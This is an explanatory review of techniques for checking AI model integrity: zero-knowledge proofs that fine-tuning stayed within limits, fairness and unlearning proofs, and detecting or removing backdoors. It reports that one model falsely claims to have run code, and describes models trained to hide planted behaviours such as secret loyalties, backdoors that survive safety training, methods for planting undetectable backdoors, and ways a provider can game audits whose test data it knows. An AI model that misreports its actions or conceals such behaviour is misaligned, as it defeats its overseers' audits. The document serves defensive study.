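| Attestation | suitable hardware, the provider's cooperation and a reference hash | usually a few per cent of speed | one bit in any measured file |
| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | text answers and samples from a reference model | under $1 per audit | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time |
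| One-word answers (Bruckner) | text answers and a trusted copy of the service | about 21 cents per model | a different model, with 7.3% errors |
| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | token probabilities | 14 cents a year for hourly checks | one step of fine-tuning |
| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | text answers at low temperature | about $2.20 a year for hourly checks | one step of fine-tuning, less reliably |
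| Seeded recomputation (DiFR) | the weights, and the seed unless randomness is off | rerunning a sample of answers | 8-bit storage of earlier tokens, within a few thousand tokens |
| Sensitive samples (He and colleagues) | the original weights to design the inputs, then answers only | fewer than 10 queries | random changes to 1% of the weights in a one-layer network |

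## Can a proof show that only a permitted change was made?

A fine-tuner can prove that a change to a model's weights stayed within certain limits, such as a maximum number of changed weights, without revealing the weights. Such limits do not restrict how much the model's behaviour can change. Researchers have also built proofs about behaviour, but these work only for small models, apply only to particular test data, or give bounds too loose to be useful.

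Any change to a model's file gives it a new hash, so a hash cannot distinguish a correction from an attack. A bank that has approved a base model and hired another company to fine-tune it needs to know more than whether the file has changed.

### Limits on the change

Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, use the term fine-tuning integrity for a guarantee that a change stayed within agreed limits, and set out three kinds of proof for it. The developer commits to the base model and the fine-tuner to the new one. An agreed policy then limits the difference between them, one weight matrix at a time, in one of these ways:

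- **Size:** the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most ε.
- **Rank:** the change has rank at most r, as a LoRA update does.
- **Count:** at most k weights changed.

The fine-tuner proves in zero knowledge that the difference between the original and new weights obeys the policy. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the fine-tuner instead proves that it ran a declared training program on committed data. A proof about the difference needs no training record, so it would also be valid for weights set by hand.

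### Proving the rank

Suppose the change to a matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). The second row is twice the first, so the change has rank one. The proof treats the four numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial, which for a rank-one change splits into a factor in X and a factor in Y:

1 + 2Y + 2X + 4XY = (1 + 2X)(1 + 2Y).

The check takes three steps:

1. The fine-tuner commits to the two factors.
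2. The verifier picks a random point, say X = 3 and Y = 5.
3. The fine-tuner proves, from the commitments, what the two models' difference and the two factors equal at that point. The difference is 1 + 10 + 6 + 60 = 77, and the factors give 7 × 11 = 77.

If the fine-tuner had secretly changed the 4 to a 5, the difference at that point would be 92. No single product equals 1 + 2Y + 2X + 5XY everywhere, so any factors the fine-tuner committed to would almost certainly fail at a random point. But a fine-tuner who knew the point in advance could commit to the constant factors 4 and 23, which multiply to 92. The fine-tuner therefore has to commit to the factors before the verifier draws the point.

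If the change is limited to rank r, the fine-tuner commits to r pairs of factors and the verifier adds up their products. With a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a 256-bit prime, a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³.

The test is exact, so rounding can make an honest fine-tuner fail it. Suppose the change is 0.3 times the one above, with rows (0.3, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.2), and the computer rounds weights to the nearest 0.5. The stored change has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which has rank two. A fine-tuner can avoid this by storing the low-rank update separately from the base weights.

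### Counting the changed weights

To prove that few weights changed, the fine-tuner commits to a list of at most k positions and the claimed change at each one. The verifier then draws a random multiplier for every weight and compares the sum of the claimed changes, each times its multiplier, with the same sum for the actual differences between the models.

In the two-weight model, suppose the policy allows one changed weight, and the fine-tuner claims to have lowered the first weight from 2 to 1. With multipliers 4 and 7, the claimed change totals −4. The old model's total is 29. If the new weights are (1, 3), the new total is 25, so the difference is −4 and the check passes. If the fine-tuner has also raised the second weight to 4, the new total is 32, so the difference is +3 and the check fails.

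Shang and Chen tested the rank and count proofs on 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The rank proof rejected all 500 changes of rank 16 when the limit was rank 8, and the count proof rejected all 500 changes that each altered 500 weights when the limit was 100 weights. Neither proof rejected any permitted change.

### The flaw in the size proof

For the size limit, the verifier puts a random plus or minus sign in front of every change and adds them up. A change of size s typically gives a sum of roughly s, ignoring its sign. The protocol repeats this m times and accepts if no sum exceeds

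τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)),

where δ is the intended error rate. With the 40 sums and δ of 0.005 that Shang and Chen used, τ is about 4.4ε.

For the protocol to be sound, an oversized change must be unlikely to produce only small sums. The published proof relies on an inequality that limits the chance of a large sum, but applies it as if it limited the chance of a small one. If a change of 1.5 times the limit ε is spread evenly over many weights, each sum exceeds the printed threshold of 4.4ε only about 0.34 per cent of the time, so 40 sums catch the change with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.0034)⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. Shang and Chen report catching 99.6 per cent of such changes, which the printed threshold cannot produce. If only one weight is changed, every sum is exactly the size of the change, so a change of 4ε would always pass.

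Adding the squares of the sums would work better, because the average squared sum equals the squared size of the change. If the threshold were set to reject 0.5 per cent of evenly spread changes exactly at the limit, 40 sums would catch about 88 per cent of changes at 1.5 times the limit, and 100 sums would catch about 99.9 per cent. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses random sums to check the updates that organisations such as hospitals contribute to a shared model. An update over the limit can still pass, but the further it exceeds the limit, the less likely this is.

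A fine-tuner can also prove the sum of squares exactly. Proof systems keep only remainders after division by a prime, so this needs a second proof that no single change is very large, as *Armadillo* (2025) explains. With a prime of 101, for example, a change of 11 has a square of 121, which leaves 20 and would pass under a limit of 25. Exact proofs can also take a lot of time and data transfer. Shang and Chen put the time for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at about 11 hours with a general-purpose proof system, compared with 19 seconds for their flawed method. In *RoFL* (2021), an exact size check on 262,000 weights required each participant to send 75 MB, 72 times as much as the update alone.

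### The test on GPT-2

Shang and Chen fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, using a rank-8 LoRA update. They then certified the whole model in 73 blocks.

| Part of the model | Limit | Blocks | Proof size | Time to check | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | rank 8 | 48 | 106 KB | 0.96 ms | 1.4 minutes |
| Feed-forward networks | size 3.0 | 24 | 1.6 MB | 9.4 ms | 4.6 minutes |
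| Table of token vectors | 200 changed weights | 1 | 30 KB | 0.10 ms | 12.4 seconds |
| Total | | 73 | 1.7 MB | 10.5 ms | 6.2 minutes |

Sending the differences themselves would have taken 216 MB and revealed them. When the researchers lowered the rank limit to 4, the system correctly rejected every attention block.

The flawed size proofs account for most of the total proof size, checking time and production time, so the table does not show how large a sound proof for the whole model would be, or how long it would take to produce and check. The prototype also simulated its polynomial commitments instead of using real ones, so even the figures for the rank proofs do not describe a secure system. The figures are better evidence of how proof size and production time change with matrix width. Proofs stayed the same size as the matrices grew from 1,024 to 8,192 weights wide, while the time to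 produce them roughly quadrupled with each doubling of the width.

The paper also claims that limits with a special structure are unavoidable, because a proof about an unstructured change must be about as long as the model. Its argument does not prove this, for two reasons. First, Alice, who has only the base weights, is supposed to run the prover and send the result to Bob, who has the new weights, but the prover needs both sets. Second, the argument assumes that telling whether two lists differ in few places or in at least three times as many takes a very long message. A short message is enough if occasional errors are acceptable, as they are in the theorem. For example, to distinguish lists that differ in 10 per cent of places from lists that differ in 30 per cent, Alice can send 100 randomly chosen entries, and Bob will be right at least about 98 per cent of the time, however long the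 lists are.

### Small changes with large effects

Even a sound proof about weights gives little assurance about behaviour. If a model's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in its weights, a change of size ε can move the output by at most Lε. For a deep network, L must cover the worst case in every layer. If each of 32 layers could double a disturbance, L would have to allow for growth by a factor of about 4 billion. Shang and Chen acknowledge that the bound can be too cautious. For a large language model, it could easily be so loose that any answer would fall within it.

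Limits on rank and count do not limit size. For example, multiplying the change with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) by a thousand leaves its rank at one. A policy can combine several limits, but a small, low-rank change can still have broad effects, as with the rank-one updates that caused emergent misalignment. An attacker who knows the policy can also look for the most harmful change it allows.

The limits can also reject harmless changes. For example, reordering a layer's neurons can alter nearly every weight in the layer, and the difference from the original weights will usually have a high rank.

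### Proofs of fairness

A provider can instead prove something about how a committed model behaves, most directly by running it on a dataset and proving the resulting score. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) did this for the demographic-parity gap, the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, using 32,768 American mortgage applications from 2022. A single proof failed beyond a few thousand applications because the running total grew too large for the proof system. They therefore split the data into 32 batches, each proved in less than four seconds. The combined result was within 0.0029 of the model's gap on the full held-out data.

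In Uddin and colleagues' work, a placeholder code in the mortgage records distorted the fairness figure. A proof can confirm that a figure was calculated correctly even when the data are bad, so they also commit to a published procedure for cleaning the data. Their system so far covers only two of the nine checks they propose for bank supervisors. It also selects the test cases with a fixed, published string, so a bank could work out the cases in advance.

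Running a large model on thousands of cases inside a proof is slow. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, avoid this by calculating a limit on the gap from the weights and a few statistics about the population. For logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1, the limit is

0.25 |w·δ| + 0.5 (|w|·Δ),

where w is the weights, δ is the difference between the two groups' average inputs, and Δ is the furthest that any person's inputs lie from their group's average. With weights (2, 3), δ = (0.1, 0) and Δ = (1, 1), this gives 0.05 + 2.5 = 2.55. Two averages between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1, so this limit rules nothing out.

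The certified limits were much looser for real networks. For one network trained on the Adult census data, the actual gap was 0.007 and the certified limit was 54.79. Another network of the same design had a gap of 0.095, about 14 times as large, and a limit of 56.99. Zhang and colleagues attribute the looseness to calculating the limit layer by layer, which also affects Lε. They suggest using the limit as a score for comparing similar models, since it generally fell as models became fairer.

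FairZK took 343 seconds on one laptop core to produce a proof for a network with 47 million weights, although the proof was 1,175 MB. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 115 days for OATH, an earlier system that proves individual decisions, on a network of similar size. However, OATH, described in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), gives evidence about decisions that customers actually received. Each customer gives the auditor a commitment to their query, which prevents the provider from replacing awkward queries before the audit. *FairProof* (2024) certifies fairness for one person's decision at a time, but Zhang and colleagues report that it took several minutes for a network with only 130 weights.

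### Passing a test known in advance

A provider who knows the test data can build a model that behaves well only on that data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the example of an insurance company that wants to refuse claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. The company trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, on data made as follows:

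1. It includes every case in the audit, with the correct decision.
2. For each of those cases, it adds copies with one detail changed very slightly, all marked "refuse".

The resulting tree gives the right decision on every audited case and refuses almost everyone else. In one experiment, a model scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and less than 30 per cent on new cases from the same population. A proof of training would not expose the trick, because the company did train the model on the data it committed to. Luck and colleagues also prove that the company can make its training data pass common statistical comparisons with the audit data by adding more copies of the audited cases.

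A similar trick defeats fairness audits. The company assigns random decisions to the audited cases, so the two groups appear to fare equally well, and marks the nearby copies according to sex or race. The researchers examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to such attacks, in some cases because the schemes relied on public test data.

The remedy is for the provider to commit to the model before the auditor draws the test cases, and for the auditor to draw new cases for each audit. Luck and colleagues prove that a model which passes such an audit also has the certified property on the wider population, up to a small error. This guarantee depends on the test cases resembling those the model will be given in use.

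### Proving that answers stayed the same

An auditor could use the same procedure to look for side effects. After the fine-tuner commits to the new model, the auditor draws fresh prompts whose answers should not change, and the fine-tuner proves what each model answers. If all 1,000 pairs of answers matched, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar prompts would get a different answer.

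If each answer is 500 tokens long, this means proving a million tokens. At about 50 tokens per second, roughly the speed of recent systems on models with some 30 billion weights, that would take five to six hours on one graphics chip. The auditor would have to compare whole-number versions of both models, since converting a model to whole numbers changes some of its answers. Such a test would take far more computation than a rank proof, but it would check directly whether behaviour was preserved. It could still miss a change that affects one prompt in a million.

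### Proving that a model has forgotten data

Sometimes the permitted change is machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data, for example after a user asks a company to delete their records. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) gives the first cryptographic definition of a proof that this has happened. The company first proves that it trained the model on a committed dataset. After a deletion request, it proves that it ran the agreed unlearning procedure correctly and that the new dataset does not contain the user's records.

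The company has to prove which procedure it used because different data can produce the same weights. In the two-weight model, with a learning rate of 1, a step on (2, 0) with desired output 3.5 has the same effect as the earlier step on (1, 0) with desired output 1. A company that trained on the first example could therefore claim to have used only the second, without changing any weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) presents a system designed to resist forgery.

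The simplest procedure is to retrain the model without the deleted data and produce a new proof of training, as zkUnlearner does. Proving unlearning this way takes at least as much computation as proving training. For a network with 10 million weights, Kaizen would need more than a week to prove even a short retraining run of 1,000 steps. The 2022 work also tested methods that adjust the existing model instead of retraining it, on linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks. Approximate methods can save computation, but a proof that the company ran one correctly does not show that it removed all of the data's influence.

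A proof of deletion covers only the record that the user identified. A copy that differs by one character would count as a different record and could remain in the dataset. The company could also keep the old weights, so users would need proofs that its answers come from the new model.

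## Can weights that pass every integrity check still contain a backdoor?

Yes, because an integrity check compares the weights in use with a reference copy, so it cannot find a backdoor that is already in the reference. If someone plants a backdoor during training, the weights will pass every check based on a hash, a signature or a proof of inference. To find the backdoor, someone has to examine the model itself. Cryptographers have proved that this is infeasible for some kinds of model. Auditors of real language models have found many planted behaviours but missed many others.

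### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can produce a backdoored model that no efficient test can tell apart from an honest one. They give the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it work out how to alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

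A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Like most modern cryptography, the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. The theorem's scope depends on what the tester can see.

The result applies to every training method if the tester can only send queries and read the answers. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the key, no efficient test of the outputs can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing some altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. But the proof doesn't cover a tester who inspects the weights, and they might notice the backdoor.

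The result is much narrower if the tester can see all the weights and the training data. It covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers, and training sets only the output layer. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and for the other, that it is hard to find a particular sparse pattern hidden in random data. The trainer can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while following the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. A proof of training would therefore miss the backdoor unless the verifier supplied those numbers or checked how the trainer generated them.

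### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but backdoors in real models may still be detectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof for visible weights does not carry over to ordinary trained models. The proof requires knowing the random distribution that honest weights come from, and nobody has a formula for that distribution after full training.

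According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), the key to one of the 2022 backdoors for visible weights gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove a stronger result for networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must consist of fixed random weights that compress the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The owner of the key can then change any input substantially while leaving the output almost the same, and nobody else can efficiently find such a pair of inputs. A detector that sees only the weights can barely tell honest weights from backdoored ones, even with unlimited computing power, because the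 two have almost the same probability distribution. If the total variation distance between the distributions is 0.01, a detector given one of the two models at random will guess correctly at most 50.5 per cent of the time.

Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions, because training also adjusts their first layer. Other researchers have extended the 2022 theorem to language models, but the extension needs a cryptographic tool that Bogdanov and colleagues describe as far from practical.

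Attackers usually plant backdoors in language models by adding poisoned training examples that pair a trigger with a harmful answer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of such examples cannot give the backdoor cryptographic protection. If training can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model normally has none.

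### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes cancel a backdoor's effect without knowing whether there is one. The user asks the model random related questions in place of the real one and calculates the answer from the replies.

Suppose the right answer is always 2x1 + 3x2, as in the two-weight model. An attacker supplies a model that is right almost everywhere but returns 0 on (4, 4), where the right answer is 20. The user can recover the right answer as follows:

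1. Pick a random point, say (6, 5), and a second point, say (8, 6), on the straight line through (4, 4) and the first point.
2. Ask the model for its outputs on these two points, which are 27 and 34.
3. Work back along the line. A linear function changes at a steady rate and the three points are equally spaced, so the output on (4, 4) should be 27 − (34 − 27) = 20.
4. Repeat with other random lines and take the median of the results.

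The model never receives the input (4, 4), so the false answer there has no effect. The model may also give false answers at some of the random points, but if it is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, at most 2 per cent of pairs will include a wrong answer, and a few bad results will not distort the median. This calculation requires each point, taken by itself, to be equally likely to fall anywhere in the permitted range. Using only points close to the query would be unsafe because the attacker could have corrupted that whole neighbourhood.

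Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar guarantees for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The user doesn't need to see the model's weights, though the decision-tree method also needs a random sample of real cases with their answers. The guarantees hold even for undetectable backdoors, but they assume that the right answers are close to a function of the relevant type.

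The method also magnifies ordinary errors, so applying it to a clean model can make its answers worse. In the example, if each output may be wrong by 0.1, the calculated answer may be wrong by 0.3. In general, the error can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. To guarantee an answer within 1 of the right one for a function of 100 inputs, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs.

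No comparable rule exists for language. Nobody knows which random prompts have answers that could be combined into a summary of a particular contract. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues present their work as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

### Audits of language models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI agent could find hidden behaviour in models. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. The agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows the average results with some of the tools the agent had in addition to ordinary chat.

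| Additional tool | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | chat | 35.5% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with many generated prompts | control over the text sent to the model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | control over the text sent to the model | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many generated prompts | control over the text sent to the model | 58.0% |
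| Steering the model towards honesty | internal states | 22.3% |

Looking inside the model helped the agent less than sending it a wide range of prompts. With the best tool, the agent succeeded 83 to 87 per cent of the time on models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents describing it, but its results improved only modestly on models that had learned from example conversations. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment does not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one.

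*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The paper reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations, which often reproduce those examples. It then picks out recurring strings and tests whether adding one to ordinary prompts sharply changes the model's behaviour.

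The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with one that produces insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would have about a 1 in 18 chance of the same result. The models had at most 14 billion weights. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed output and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

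Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had planted themselves. Their own method needs the suspect model's internal states and a second model that the auditor believes to be clean. They fine-tune the second model to reproduce the suspect's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. In four backdoored models made by other researchers, the method ranked trigger-related prompts well above chance, scoring between 0.40 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random orderings scored 0.17 to 0.31. The test somewhat favoured the method because Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

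An auditor who can fine-tune the suspect model can also test it for a specific behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the model on examples that openly show a suspected behaviour, but let only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour learns to show it more readily than a clean model does. In one set of tests, this method distinguished five models with hidden behaviours from their clean counterparts, which ten prompting attacks failed to do. It also distinguished all seven AuditBench models tested from the original Qwen3-14B.

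The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Training 5 per cent of the adjustable weights produced 64 per cent as much of this behaviour as training all of them. The figure was zero for two behaviours the model was not known to have. The auditor still has to guess which behaviour to look for, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

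Outsiders did much worse in a public contest that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an entrant's account, contestants received the full weights of three backdoored models with 671 billion weights each, access to their answers and internal states, and a smaller model for practice. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, reports that three people fully solved one of the large models and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. About 15 people found the practice model's trigger, the first 15 digits of pi, which was easier to find than intended because any mention of pi often worked. Few individuals can run the large models themselves, so a well-equipped laboratory might have done better.

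A backdoor's trigger can be hard to find even when its harmful behaviour is already known. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew what the backdoor did and searched for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A monitor can sometimes catch a backdoor in use even if an audit missed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a simple linear test of a model's internal states that scored triggered inputs higher than ordinary ones more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the test without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The model had a known, deliberately planted backdoor, so the result does not show how the test would perform on others.

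### What removal does to other behaviour

Removing a backdoor is itself an edit, with the usual risk of side effects. The cleanest method is to train a new model without the poisoned data, but this takes a lot of computation and someone must first identify those data. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) compares removal methods on an image classifier that sorts small pictures into ten categories. After retraining from scratch, the backdoor worked about 10 per cent of the time, no more than chance, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was about 89 per cent. After fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked about 18 per cent of the time. Two methods that add noise to limit the influence of individual training examples left much of the backdoor in place and reached only 50 to 55 per cent accuracy.

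Knowing the attack makes removal more precise. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) removed known backdoors almost completely from image models, which kept 96 per cent of their ordinary accuracy on average. At that rate, a model that was right 80 per cent of the time would drop to about 77 per cent.

Fine-tuning has removed backdoors from language models in some studies but not in others. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived safety training, and that training against harmful prompts could make them harder to detect. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless programming data did remove backdoors. However, that study counted a backdoor as working only if the model reproduced a long secret key exactly, and exact reproduction is easier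 to disrupt than a general tendency to write insecure code. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can, in theory, add a layer to a network and rewrite it so that its outputs stay the same but the usual training algorithm never changes its weights. A defender would notice that training had no effect.

Pruning deletes the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 when the trigger is present and 1 on ordinary prompts, and its outgoing weight is 2. Deleting it removes 10 from the next layer's sum on triggered prompts, but also 2 on every ordinary prompt. Pruning may also delete the wrong parts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that the internal features that best detect a trigger do not necessarily control the model's response to it.

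Filtering out one trigger phrase before it reaches the model is not enough to stop a backdoor, though it would avoid changing the weights. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger can also set off a backdoor.

An engineer who removes a backdoor by changing the weights has to test and sign the new version, just as they would a converted copy. Its users have to trust that the engineer did not plant another backdoor.
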